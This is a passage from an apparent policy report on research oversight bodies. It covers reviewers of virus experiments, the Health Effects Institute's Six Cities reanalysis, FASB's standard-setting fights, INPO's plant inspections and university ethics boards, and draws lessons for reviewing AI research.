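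Virologists can answer that some reviewers have to understand the experiments. Most people who know how a change in a flu virus might affect its spread have held NIH grants or hope to. A board without them would make more mistakes, and virologists would have good grounds for ignoring it. Critics reply that the public has a stake too. The Center for Health Security (2023) argued that people everywhere have a legitimate interest in protection because pathogens can cross borders, and that the government should give public safety due weight against researchers' concerns. An epidemiologist or infectious disease doctor who does not alter viruses might satisfy both requirements, and the policy allows such members but does not require them to be a majority.

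Better appointments would still not remove a disagreement about what the research is worth, which Breit's reviewers did not have with their authors in 1940. GAO interviewed eight experts, chosen for a range of views. Seven said that experiments of this kind had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven said that they could pose risks to safety or security. They split four to four on whether the research had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Eight people are too few to show how common each view is, but the split matters because reviewers have to weigh benefits against risks. Someone who thinks the benefits are close to nil will regard nearly every approval as a mistake, and someone who thinks these experiments help prepare for pandemics will regard many refusals as mistakes.

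A reviewer might earn some trust from both camps by issuing a long series of rulings that both could study, but none has had the chance so far. NSABB ruled on two papers, the P3CO group ruled on four projects, and the 2024 policy never got started. The new body is to publish a yearly report, which could show what it refused and why. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, says the policy will "restore public trust".

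The agencies had to establish the body by late October 2026 at the latest and issue their guidance by late November. As of early December, neither a list of members nor NIH's guidance appears to have come out. The suspended projects cannot move forward until both are in place, according to NIH's notice to researchers about the policy, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

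## The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) is a small non-profit in Massachusetts that studies how air pollution affects health. Since 1980 it has drawn most of its money from two parties that often oppose each other: the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which limits pollution, and the vehicle makers, which have to meet the limits. HEI commissions studies, publishes a judgment of each one, and occasionally checks other people's work. Unlike reviewers of virus research, it does not approve or forbid experiments.

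### Why two opponents shared an institute

In the late 1970s EPA and the car industry were fighting over emission limits. In 1977 Congress required the agency to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required manufacturers to show that theirs did not. According to Guston and colleagues, the law put a heavy burden on the companies but gave EPA no more reason to trust their research. Greenbaum (2022), who was HEI's president for many years, calls the result "dueling, defensive science" in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*.

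Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran EPA's office for vehicle pollution, persuaded the heads of the car companies to try a shared institute. Its first board included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. The chairman was Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor whom President Nixon had ordered fired. Cox had shown that he would not give way to a powerful employer, though he was not an expert on exhaust fumes. The account in Guston and colleagues is friendly, since an EPA official wrote it and Powers co-wrote the workshop report.

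### Who decides what

EPA and the industry each gave about $3 million a year, so neither could threaten to withdraw the whole budget over a result it disliked, as Congress could with the Office of Technology Assessment. But the founding agreement did not provide for increases, and the budget was still about $6 million in 2000, although prices had roughly doubled by then.

EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree to the members of HEI's board, and HEI asks both sides what they need to know when it writes its research plan every five years. After that, the sponsors have no part in choosing, supervising or reviewing studies. The board appoints the scientific committees without consulting them.

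HEI's research committee invites applications, obtains outside reviews and recommends studies to the board. HEI signs a contract with the scientists it chooses, which gives it more control than an ordinary grant would. It can define the work, make separate groups collaborate and audit the data as the study proceeds.

A separate review committee judges the finished study. MDWiki's *Health Effects Institute* notes that the committee's members have no role in selecting or overseeing studies. People who picked a project and supervised it for three years might not notice that it had failed, and would find it awkward to say so if they did. NIH had a similar difficulty when it both funded virus experiments and organized the experts who reviewed them.

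HEI publishes the scientists' full report with the review committee's commentary on its strengths and weaknesses, whether or not the study found any harm. The scientists can also publish in journals, but their report to HEI must cover every analysis they performed, so they can't report only the ones that worked.

HEI takes no position on policy. According to Greenbaum, the board was concerned that if HEI ever supported a particular policy, people might read its later findings as a defence of that policy. He also says HEI has failed if nobody uses its work to make better decisions. It therefore has to choose questions that matter to regulators without telling them what to do with the answers.

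### The National Academy's criticisms

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI and found its research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. HEI had technical credibility but not enough salience. Part of the delay comes from HEI's structure, because competitions, audits and a second committee all take time. A regulator with a legal deadline may have to decide before the most trustworthy study is ready.

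The Academy also thought HEI's agenda and range of sponsors were too narrow. It advised HEI to look for money outside the car industry and to be less strict about balancing its funding. HEI enlarged its board, began to study pollution from sources other than vehicles, and started reanalyzing other scientists' data.

The people who breathe the polluted air had no part in the original agreement. *HEI Annual Report 2025* lists an advisory council for community health research that includes local organizers, one of them from the South Bronx. The council advises one programme, while EPA and the companies must still approve the board.

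### The dispute over the Six Cities data

HEI's best-known work began with a dispute over confidential medical records. In *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993) followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years. After allowing for smoking and other risks, they found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. Two years later, Pope and other colleagues found a difference of 17% using American Cancer Society records of 552,138 adults. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across.

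In 1997 EPA relied partly on these studies to set a new limit on fine particles. Trucking companies and other industry groups sued and said compliance would cost the trucking industry $45 billion a year. According to Down To Earth's *Drive against diesel* (2000), the American Petroleum Institute had already attacked both studies, and some scientists told Congress that other pollutants or less healthy habits in dirty cities might explain the deaths.

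Critics wanted the raw data, and some argued that the public had a right to any data paid for with federal money. The researchers answered that they had promised their subjects confidentiality, and they refused to give the records to industry lawyers, as Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA* reported. In April 1997, Harvard dean James Ware offered HEI and analysts of its choosing access to the Six Cities data. The Cancer Society later made a similar offer.

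### How HEI ran the reanalysis

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes the procedure. The board first appointed a panel of nine experts to supervise the work. It excluded anyone previously affiliated with either study but did not automatically exclude people who had spoken publicly about EPA's proposal. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about research of this kind. A separate advisory board included employees of Mobil, General Motors and EPA, and an official of the American Lung Association, which had campaigned for the limit. The advisory board's members could comment on the plan but did not carry it out.

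The panel then invited applications to do the reanalysis, and thirteen teams from the United States, Canada and Europe responded. It first judged their competence, then considered the best few for conflicts of interest, such as research meant to support one side, close ties to the original investigators, or authorship of EPA's summary of the evidence. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, most of whose members worked in Canada and so had less at stake in an American rule.

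In March 1998 HEI, the panel, the original investigators and Krewski's team signed an agreement about the data:

- The original investigators kept ownership of their data, and nobody outside the project could see it without their written consent.
- The team received full access, but had to work in a dedicated, secure computing facility and return or destroy its copies afterwards.
- HEI could show the team's new data to its own reviewers if they agreed to keep it confidential.
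- The original investigators could publish comments alongside the results, but could not take part in the reanalysis.

HEI opened the team's plan to public comment that April, so critics could object to the methods before anyone knew which side the results would favour.

### What the team recomputed

Auditors took random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study and compared them with the computer files. They found mistakes in both studies. A programming error had dropped about 1% of the observation time in the Six Cities study. Errors in the Cancer Society study had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Restoring them slightly increased the estimated risk from pollution. The auditors could not check the Cancer Society study's pollution figures against the raw measurements, because the original investigators had never collected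 those measurements from the many agencies that made them. So the team built its own figures from EPA databases and got essentially the same results.

The team then repeated the main calculations. The original investigators had used a standard statistical model in which each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air multiplies the death rate by the same factor. The relative risk is the death rate in the most polluted city divided by the rate in the least polluted, after adjusting for other differences.

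| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in fine particles between most and least polluted city | 18.6 µg/m³ | 24.5 µg/m³ |
| Relative risk, original study | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Reanalysis, rescaled to a gap of 10 µg/m³ | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The last row is calculated from the model as 1.28^(10/18.6) ≈ 1.14 and 1.18^(10/24.5) ≈ 1.07. On this common scale, the estimated effect in the Six Cities study was about twice as large as in the other study, although their margins of error overlap. The reanalysis confirmed that each group had calculated its results correctly, but it did not remove the difference between their estimates.

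The team spent most of its effort testing whether different assumptions would make the effect disappear. People in polluted cities might have had more dangerous jobs, for example, so the team scored occupations from 0 for very clean to 6 for very dirty. Adding the score barely changed the link between pollution and deaths from all causes. The team also tested more than 30 other possible explanations, from altitude to health services.

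A few of the tests did weaken the association. It shrank when the team allowed for the fact that neighbouring cities tend to have similar pollution and death rates, and so are not fully independent evidence. It also shrank when the team included sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. In the Six Cities study, it fell substantially but stayed statistically significant when the team accounted for the general decline in particles over the years. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible for the deaths. HEI's reviewers agreed, and added that no single study of this kind could prove that pollution caused them.

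### How each side responded

After HEI previewed the results in April 2000, before the full report came out that July, the president of the American Lung Association said, "This research vindicates EPA." Glenn Keller, the head of the Engine Manufacturers Association, had not read the study but told Truckinginfo that "certainly there is some connection" between particles and health. He wanted to know whether there was a level below which particles did little harm. Lester Grant, a senior EPA scientist, later said the work went "a long way" towards ending the controversy, according to California Healthline's *EPA Study Review Links Soot to Early Deaths*.

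Steven Milloy, a critic of EPA, was not persuaded, and wrote in Fox News' *The EPA's Secret Science* that HEI had got the same results because it had used essentially the same methods. This is a fair description of the replication but ignores the months of work on alternative models. He made a stronger point when he noted that the team had not allowed for the effects of diet or genetics on death rates. He also noted that the report had arrived three years after EPA completed its rule.

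The dispute continued but shifted. In *EPA fine particulate proposal not grounded in sound science* (2012), the American Petroleum Institute argued that EPA had not proved cause and effect below the limits then in force. This was a narrower claim than saying the original studies were unsound. By 2025 the institute was one of HEI's financial supporters. Others still rejected the studies altogether. In 2018 EPA's administrator, Scott Pruitt, revived the charge of "secret science". Harvard Magazine's *Air quality’s critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* recounts the scrutiny the Six Cities researchers had faced for keeping their data confidential.

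The 1998 agreement kept the records closed to everyone else, so people who distrusted HEI could check the results no better than before. The reanalysts' independence also became harder to defend over time. According to EPA, Krewski went on to study the same Cancer Society subjects with HEI's support. When the epidemiologist James Enstrom published a paper reporting no link between particles and deaths in the society's data, Krewski and two other members of his team joined Pope in criticizing it, as Enstrom complained in his reply. They may have been right about the paper, but a sceptic could no longer regard them as outsiders to Pope's research.

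The best evidence of researchers' trust in HEI is that Harvard and the Cancer Society gave it records they had withheld from industry lawyers. However, they were under heavy pressure to give the records to someone, and in October 1998 Congress passed a law allowing the public to request some federally funded data. The agreement with HEI also protected their subjects and their ownership of the records. The reanalysis upheld their findings, so nobody learned whether they would have accepted an unfavourable verdict. An AI laboratory that cannot publish dangerous data could use a similar arrangement, in which a small outside team examines the data and publishes its methods and conclusions, provided the methods are not themselves hazardous.

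### When one funder changes course

HEI's accounts show how far its funding has moved from equal shares:

| Source of income | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EPA grants for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| Industry | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Other | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |

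EPA's total contribution rose, but more of it went to a separate programme on oil and gas production. If only EPA's air pollution grants are compared with the industry's money, the agency's share fell from 45% to 30%. This comparison somewhat overstates the imbalance, because the accounts do not separate the vehicle makers from other companies. HEI also spent about $2.5 million more than it received in the second year, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million, too little to cover many more deficits of that size.

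In September 2025 EPA awarded HEI $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a database of federal awards. That is $3 million a year, the same as in the early 1980s, but it now buys roughly a quarter as much. Even so, HEI did better than many recipients of EPA money. Grant Witness' *EPA Report for Week of May 4, 2026* (2026) put the total funding lost through disrupted EPA grants at $28.46 billion. Congress helped by rejecting the president's proposal to halve EPA's 2026 budget. The final reduction was 4%, according to Healthy Schools Network's *EPA’s School Environment Health Program Supported by Congress*.

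Having two funders gave HEI some protection when EPA's core grants fell, because industry's payments stayed steady. But equal funding was never designed for a regulator that loses interest in HEI's findings. In January 2026 EPA said it would stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). HEI can still produce sound estimates of how many people die from fine particles, but they will have less influence on the agency's decisions. The companies may then question paying for evidence that their regulator no longer uses in this way. EPA's administrator also keeps a say in who joins the board, however small the agency's contribution becomes.

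## The accounting standards board and the nuclear operators' institute

The Health Effects Institute can lose funding whenever a sponsor withdraws. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) had a similar problem until 2002, when Congress required American public companies to fund it. FASB is a private body that sets the rules those companies use to calculate their profits. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), also private, inspects and grades American nuclear power plants.

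The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) both depend on a public regulator for part of their authority. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes companies follow FASB's standards. INPO cannot order an unsafe plant to shut down, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. Companies have kept cooperating with both bodies despite disliking many of their conclusions, although FASB does most of its work in public and INPO tells the public almost nothing about any particular plant.

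### Why FASB's predecessors lost standing

Congress gave the SEC power over company accounts in 1934, and the SEC left most of the work to accountants. A Committee on Accounting Procedure wrote the accounting rules from 1939 to 1959, and an Accounting Principles Board wrote them from 1959 to 1973 (Zeff, 2021, *Evolution of U.S. Regulation and the Standard-Setting Process...*). Their members were unpaid and part-time, and many remained partners in accounting firms. A partner who voted for a strict rule could expect complaints from the firm's clients.

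The Accounting Principles Board had trouble enforcing its rules early on. In 1962 Congress introduced a tax credit for companies that bought equipment, and the board ruled that they must spread the benefit over the life of the equipment instead of reporting it all as profit at once. Several of the largest accounting firms would not make their clients comply. The SEC then said it would accept either method, and the board gave way in 1964. It tried again in 1971, but Congress passed a law that let companies choose. The next year a study group led by Francis Wheat, a former SEC commissioner, recommended a new board with full-time members.

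### How FASB works

FASB began in 1973 with seven paid members, who had to cut their ties with former employers. A separate foundation appoints them, and its trustees are supposed to shield them from pressure by accounting firms and companies with an interest in the rules. SEC (2003), a policy statement, describes five-year terms that the trustees can renew once. Most of the trustees must have been away from accounting firms for at least two years. The SEC also expects to be consulted on planned appointments, but the foundation makes the final choice. In 1996, after consulting the SEC, the foundation added trustees with no special interest in the outcome of accounting rules.

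Before adopting a standard, FASB publishes a draft, invites written comments, and may hold public hearings. It then votes and publishes its reasons, along with those of any dissenting members. A company whose argument is rejected can at least see how FASB assessed it.

The SEC recognized FASB's standards as authoritative in December 1973 but kept the power to reject them. It has rarely done so, though in 1978 it declined to require FASB's rule on accounting for oil and gas exploration costs. According to the 2003 statement, the SEC does not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects "so long as" the conclusions are in the interest of investor protection.

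For its first thirty years, FASB was funded by donations and sales of its publications, and many of the donors were accounting firms and companies that had to follow its rules. The danger that donors would seek influence became clear after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had considered giving $500,000 to the foundation behind FASB's international counterpart, and an email from Enron's auditor showed that the company's chief accountant wanted to know whether the gift would bring access to the people in charge.

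Congress replaced the donations with a mandatory annual fee in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Every public company must pay a share based on its stock-market value, so a company can no longer stop paying because it dislikes a rule. The SEC reviews the fee, which cannot exceed FASB's recoverable expenses. The stated aim is an "independent, stable source of funding".

### The fight over stock options

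A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a fixed price. A company whose shares trade at $50 might give its staff a million options to buy at $50 within ten years. Under a rule from 1972, its recorded cost would have been the market price minus the option price, which is zero. But the options have value, because the shares may rise and the employee loses nothing if they fall. If they are worth $20 each under a pricing model, the company would have paid its staff $20 million without recording it as an expense.

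FASB took up the question of how to account for employee stock options in the mid-1980s, and in June 1993 it published a draft that would have made companies deduct the options' value from profit. The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* recounts the response. FASB received more than 500 letters before it published the draft. Technology workers rallied in Silicon Valley after a memo warned them that "7 FASB Bureaucrats" were threatening their security. The six largest accounting firms sent a joint letter of concern, and the Senate passed a nearly unanimous resolution urging FASB to stop. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, had supported FASB but now advised it not to risk its future.

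In October 1995 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) backed down and let companies report the cost of employee stock options in a note to their accounts instead of deducting it from profits. Arthur Levitt, who had advised FASB to do so as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, later called his advice "the biggest mistake I made", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

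The companies had argued that the rule would make it harder for them to raise money. A study described in strategy+business found no direct evidence for this, and found that the 348 companies that had criticized the proposal were among the most cash-rich in the country. The proposal would also have put a price on executives' pay when the press was calling it excessive, which gave executives another reason to object. Outsiders could investigate the companies' motives because FASB's procedure had put their objections on record.

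FASB tried again after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. According to CFO, its chairman, Robert Herz, told Congress that a proposed three-year ban on the change would show that politicians were willing to intervene for reasons other than sound reporting. The House passed a bill to block most of the rule, but the Senate did not take it up, and in December 2004 FASB issued a standard requiring companies to deduct the cost. FASB's members were full-time and formally independent in both fights, but in the second, the SEC supported them, several companies had already adopted the method voluntarily, and FASB no longer needed donations.

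### Fair value in 2009

The compulsory fee did not protect FASB during the financial crisis. FASB's fair-value rules required banks to report many of their investments at the price they would sell for in an orderly sale. By 2008 some mortgage securities had almost no buyers, and banks complained that the few available prices were far below what the securities would eventually pay. Reporting those prices reduced the banks' profits and sometimes the capital they could count toward regulators' requirements.

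At a House hearing on 12 March 2009, members of both parties told Herz to change the rules quickly and warned that Congress would act if he did not. Herz later wrote that it had seemed clear from the start that the discussion would not be neutral. Within a week FASB published proposals and gave the public about two weeks to comment. It voted on 2 April, three weeks after the hearing.

One change gave banks more room for judgment when a market had little trading. The other applied to securities that a bank did not intend to sell and probably would not have to sell. Suppose a bank paid $100 for such a security, the market price has dropped to $60, and the bank expects borrowers' defaults to cost it $10. Under the old rule, once the bank judged the fall to be more than temporary, it deducted the whole $40 from its profit. Under the new rule, it deducted $10 and reported the other $30 elsewhere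 in its accounts. FASB adopted the second change by a vote of 3 to 2.

FASB had some defence. SEC staff had already recommended clearer guidance on inactive markets and reconsidering how companies wrote down investments, and FASB refused to suspend fair value accounting altogether, which some bankers wanted. It might have made similar changes without the hearing, but it almost certainly would not have made them in three weeks. The comment period of about two weeks also gave investors little chance to answer an industry that had been lobbying for months.

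### The budget threat of 2025

The fee has a weakness of its own. The 2002 law made FASB's funding depend on the SEC, so Congress can cut off the money by restricting the SEC. House Republicans targeted the funding in 2025 over a 2023 FASB rule that makes companies disclose much more about their income taxes, including any country or state that receives 5% or more of the total. Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported a spending proposal that would have barred the SEC from approving FASB's budget until FASB withdrew the rule.

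FASB did not withdraw the rule, and the final law left the threat out. CFO Dive quotes Jack Castonguay, an accounting professor at Hofstra University, calling the threat "unprecedented". *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts* (Flook and Leddy, 2026) reports that investors supported the rule and business lobbyists disliked it. The next year's House bill also dropped the threat, but *House Panel Advances Bill Slashing IRS Enforcement Budget, SEC Funds*, also by Flook and Leddy, reports that the committee told the SEC to recommend ways of easing the rule.

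FASB may have found it easier to resist pressure because the rule was already final and companies were preparing to follow it, whereas in 1994 its opponents only had to stop a draft. A review body for research would seldom have this advantage, since authors will object most strongly before a ruling is final.

### How INPO inspects a plant

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry that obeying regulations would not guarantee safety and that it should also set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Taylor and Wolak (2012) report in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk in the Financial Services* that the founders first considered filling its board with outsiders, but others argued that the industry would not see such a board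 as legitimate. The directors have been utility executives ever since.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about twenty. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and one or two more writing up and discussing their findings.

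On these figures, INPO carried out 33 inspections a year and borrowed about 220 people a year, each for a single visit. The borrowed inspectors knew what a well-run control room looked like because they worked in one, and they took ideas back to their own plants. HEI had excluded anyone affiliated with the studies it was checking, but INPO excludes only employees of the utility under inspection. It also pays its permanent staff as much as the industry does, so it does not lose them to the plants. Utilities funded INPO according to the number of reactors they owned, paying just under $1 million per reactor in 2010.

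INPO also works only on safety and has resisted calls to take up other industry causes. The American Petroleum Institute (API), by contrast, wrote safety standards for drilling and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already reach.

### Grades and embarrassment

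INPO gives each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2010 about 40% of sites received a 1, another 40 to 50% a 2, and most of the rest a 3 or 4. A 5 leads to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Once a year INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. An executive whose site received a 4 has to explain it on the spot. At the dinner with other guests, INPO names only the sites that received a 1.

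The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on more than a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main independent study of INPO. INPO's grades work on chief executives, who can order changes the next morning. One told Rees that seeing the grades "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment".

Rees also read dozens of INPO's inspection reports and found the wording restrained and tactful. INPO had been sending them to the whole industry, and chief executives were nervous about what the reports might reveal. It later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and Taylor and Wolak report that INPO's head, James Ellis, says discussions became more candid. Ellis had an interest in saying so, but Rees's reading of the earlier reports supports him. INPO still tells every chief executive the grade, but shares the evidence behind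 it only with the plant's owner.

Poor INPO grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own, insures their plants against damage and lost power. Its staff can visit INPO to see the grades, and it charges better-rated sites lower premiums. INPO membership is voluntary, but a utility that left would have to show the insurer an equivalent form of oversight and would risk losing its cover. No utility had tried this by 2010.

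### Peach Bottom

INPO's dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, showed the extent of its power. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found "clear evidence of declining performance" and longstanding problems, according to a chronology by Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. The next year an NRC inspector saw an operator dozing at the controls. INPO found serious problems again a year after its first report. Its president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but a further inspection found many faults.

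In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric proposed a plan to restart it, and INPO asked an industry panel to judge the plan. The panel condemned it and harshly criticized the company's senior managers, several of whom lost their jobs in 1988. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

The oil spill commission treats this as the moment INPO acquired real power. But more than two years passed between INPO's first finding and the shutdown, and the government had to order the plant closed. People living nearby did not know about the problems during that time, though INPO and the company knew about them in detail.

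The utility executives on the industry panel were willing to say that Philadelphia Electric had bad managers, while the NRC was reluctant to make such judgments. In 2004 the NRC's chairman told a Senate hearing that it was "not in the business of managing these utilities", according to Stoneturn Consultants' *From Three Mile Island to the Future* (2011). The executives were also hard for the company to dismiss, because they ran nuclear plants themselves and could not be accused of hostility to nuclear power.

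### Did the plants become safer?

American plants ran better after 1979. A 1996 study by Paul David and two colleagues, which Taylor and Wolak cite, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell after Three Mile Island. It fell most at the plants where it had been highest, as one would expect if INPO's pressure worked on those plants. Stoneturn Consultants report that the average radiation dose among exposed workers fell by more than 90%.

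The lack of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors ran for about 3,000 reactor-years between the accident and 2010. If the true meltdown rate were 1 in 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of seeing none in that time would be e⁻³, or about 5%. So the record rules out much higher rates with reasonable confidence, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean a meltdown about every ten years in a country with 100 reactors.

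It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. All the utilities joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Ownership also became more concentrated. According to Taylor and Wolak, 101 utilities had a stake in a nuclear plant in 1991, but by 2012 ten of them owned more than 70% of capacity. Some states began to pay owners more for plants that ran more of the time, which gave owners a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns.

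Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, made a better comparison. About half of the country's reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies, and she compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at the others. Safety improved after the sales. INPO inspected both groups, so its inspections alone cannot easily explain the difference, and ownership or profit must have mattered as well. INPO probably contributed to the general improvement, but no study has isolated its effect.

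INPO did not catch everything either. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC and the plant's owner had both missed chances to prevent it.

### What the public cannot see

GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991) indicates how much safety information INPO's secrecy kept from the public. The NRC was publishing about 90 notices of possible safety problems a year. Over two years it dropped about 12 others because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. One concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants, which could have disabled a safety system. The public could still read the individual plants' incident reports, but would not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. GAO advised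 the NRC to publish its notices whether or not INPO had issued a warning.

GAO found no evidence that the NRC was then using INPO's inspections in place of its own, although in 1982 the NRC had cut back one series of special inspections because INPO was doing similar ones. NRC inspectors now read INPO's reports at the plants but may not take copies. This partly protects the public, since a government employee sees the findings, but a resident who doubts the NRC cannot check them.

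INPO argued to GAO that publication would make plant staff less open. It said a company facing public criticism would defend itself and aim to meet the legal minimum instead of trying to excel. An advocacy group founded by Ralph Nader sued to obtain some of INPO's reports on plant incidents. A federal appeals court ruled against the group in 1992, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1993. Rees obtained INPO documents only because one utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal agency and had to release them.

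The Sillin report, a review the industry commissioned in 1985, proposed a compromise of naming the excellent plants and those that needed special attention while keeping the detailed findings private. According to Stoneturn Consultants, this was the report's only recommendation that the industry rejected. Stoneturn wanted utilities to publish their own results, as the owner of one low-rated plant in Washington State had recently done. Publishing grades would not expose what a control-room operator told an inspector, but it might make INPO more reluctant to give a 4, since the grade would then affect share prices and local politics as well as an executive's pride.

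The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has asked whether a body funded by the nuclear industry can judge that industry impartially. This question is hard for a closed body to answer. INPO's best evidence of impartiality is how it treats bad plants, but it keeps that evidence secret except in a few cases, such as Peach Bottom.

### Open procedure and closed peer review

| | FASB | INPO |
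| --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | Public companies, through a compulsory fee | Utilities, according to how many reactors they own |
| Who governs it | Trustees, most from outside accounting firms | Utility executives |
| Who does the work | Full-time members without ties to former employers | Permanent inspectors and others on loan from utilities |
| What outsiders can read | Drafts, comments, votes and dissents | Little about any named plant |
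| Who can enforce its conclusions | SEC | NRC, the insurer and other utilities |

Companies can accept a FASB rule they dislike because they had a chance to argue against it and can read the board's response. Utilities accept INPO's criticism because it comes from people who do the same job and will keep it confidential. Both bodies also rely on compulsion, so compliance is an imperfect measure of trust. The changed tone of INPO's reports is better evidence of trust, since no regulator can order people to be frank.

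Outsiders lose less under FASB's open process than under INPO's private one, but they still lose something. Opponents can see from a draft rule what to attack and how long they have. A company with large option grants will hire lobbyists to fight a rule that costs it $20 million, whereas an investor with a few hundred shares will not write a letter. In 1995 investors got only a note at the back of the accounts. INPO keeps its grades private, which gives politicians less to fight over, but people living near a plant have to trust executives they never chose.

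A committee reviewing dangerous AI papers could publish its general rules for comment, as FASB does, and discuss individual papers in private. INPO's experience suggests that authors would then be more candid, but outsiders would have little reason to believe the committee was strict.

### Why researchers are a harder case

FASB and INPO deal with firms, which can pay a fee, buy insurance and order their staff to cooperate. Only 26 utilities ran nuclear plants in 2010, so INPO could gather all their chief executives in one room. AI research has a few large companies that resemble utilities in these respects, but also thousands of academics and independent programmers, who have no chief executive for a review body to summon.

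Nuclear operators also have an unusual reason to care about each other's mistakes. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other utility executives after Three Mile Island, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* likewise says the industry supports INPO because utilities recognize that one utility's actions affect them all. Electricity has other sources, so a frightened public could do without nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak think banks lacked this incentive before the 2008 crisis because people regard finance as essential, which limits how far the public can punish the whole industry.

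The incentive has limits even among nuclear operators. A plant that spends $15 to produce a megawatt-hour usually sells it for $50 to $60, but in the Texas heat of 2011 the price reached $3,000. At that price a 1,000-megawatt plant earns nearly $3 million an hour above its running costs, compared with about $40,000 at ordinary prices. An owner who postpones a repair to keep running keeps all of that money, but an accident would also harm every other nuclear operator.

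AI researchers share a fate to some extent, because a serious accident could bring restrictions on the whole field, much as NIH's suspensions in 2025 stopped tuberculosis projects along with more alarming ones. But a researcher who works on translation software may reasonably expect to keep her job after someone else's model helps a criminal, and businesses that depend on AI will not readily give it up. She therefore has less reason than a utility executive to spend two weeks inspecting someone else's laboratory.

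Competition makes peer inspection even harder. Reactors come in a small number of known designs, and when INPO began, most utilities sold power in separate territories, so an inspector borrowed from another utility could learn little that would hurt the host's business. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator warned the oil spill commission that oil companies might be reluctant to let inspectors from other companies see their technical secrets. AI companies compete for the same customers, and an engineer on loan from a rival would see what that rival most wants to know.

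## University ethics boards and Stanford's panel for AI research

University researchers in medicine and psychology have submitted projects to ethics boards for decades. Surveys of these researchers about their boards give the most direct evidence of what researchers want from reviewers. Since 2020, a panel of professors at Stanford University has reviewed AI projects that an ordinary ethics board would decline to consider.

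### What institutional review boards cover

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee, usually at a university or hospital, that must approve research on human subjects before it begins. American boards follow a federal regulation called the Common Rule. Its principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Researchers describe their plan, its risks and their precautions. The board approves the plan, asks for changes or, rarely, rejects it.

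Most AI research never reaches an ethics board. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, explain that the Common Rule covers research about people, so many boards decline to review projects about algorithms. Under the rule, boards should also ignore the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. A psychologist who watches fifty volunteers choose passwords would therefore have to consult the board, while a team that trains a model to guess passwords might not. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the Stanford panel's web page, acknowledges a reason for the limit on what boards consider. Almost any action carries some risk of harm, so a board that could weigh every distant consequence could object to nearly anything.

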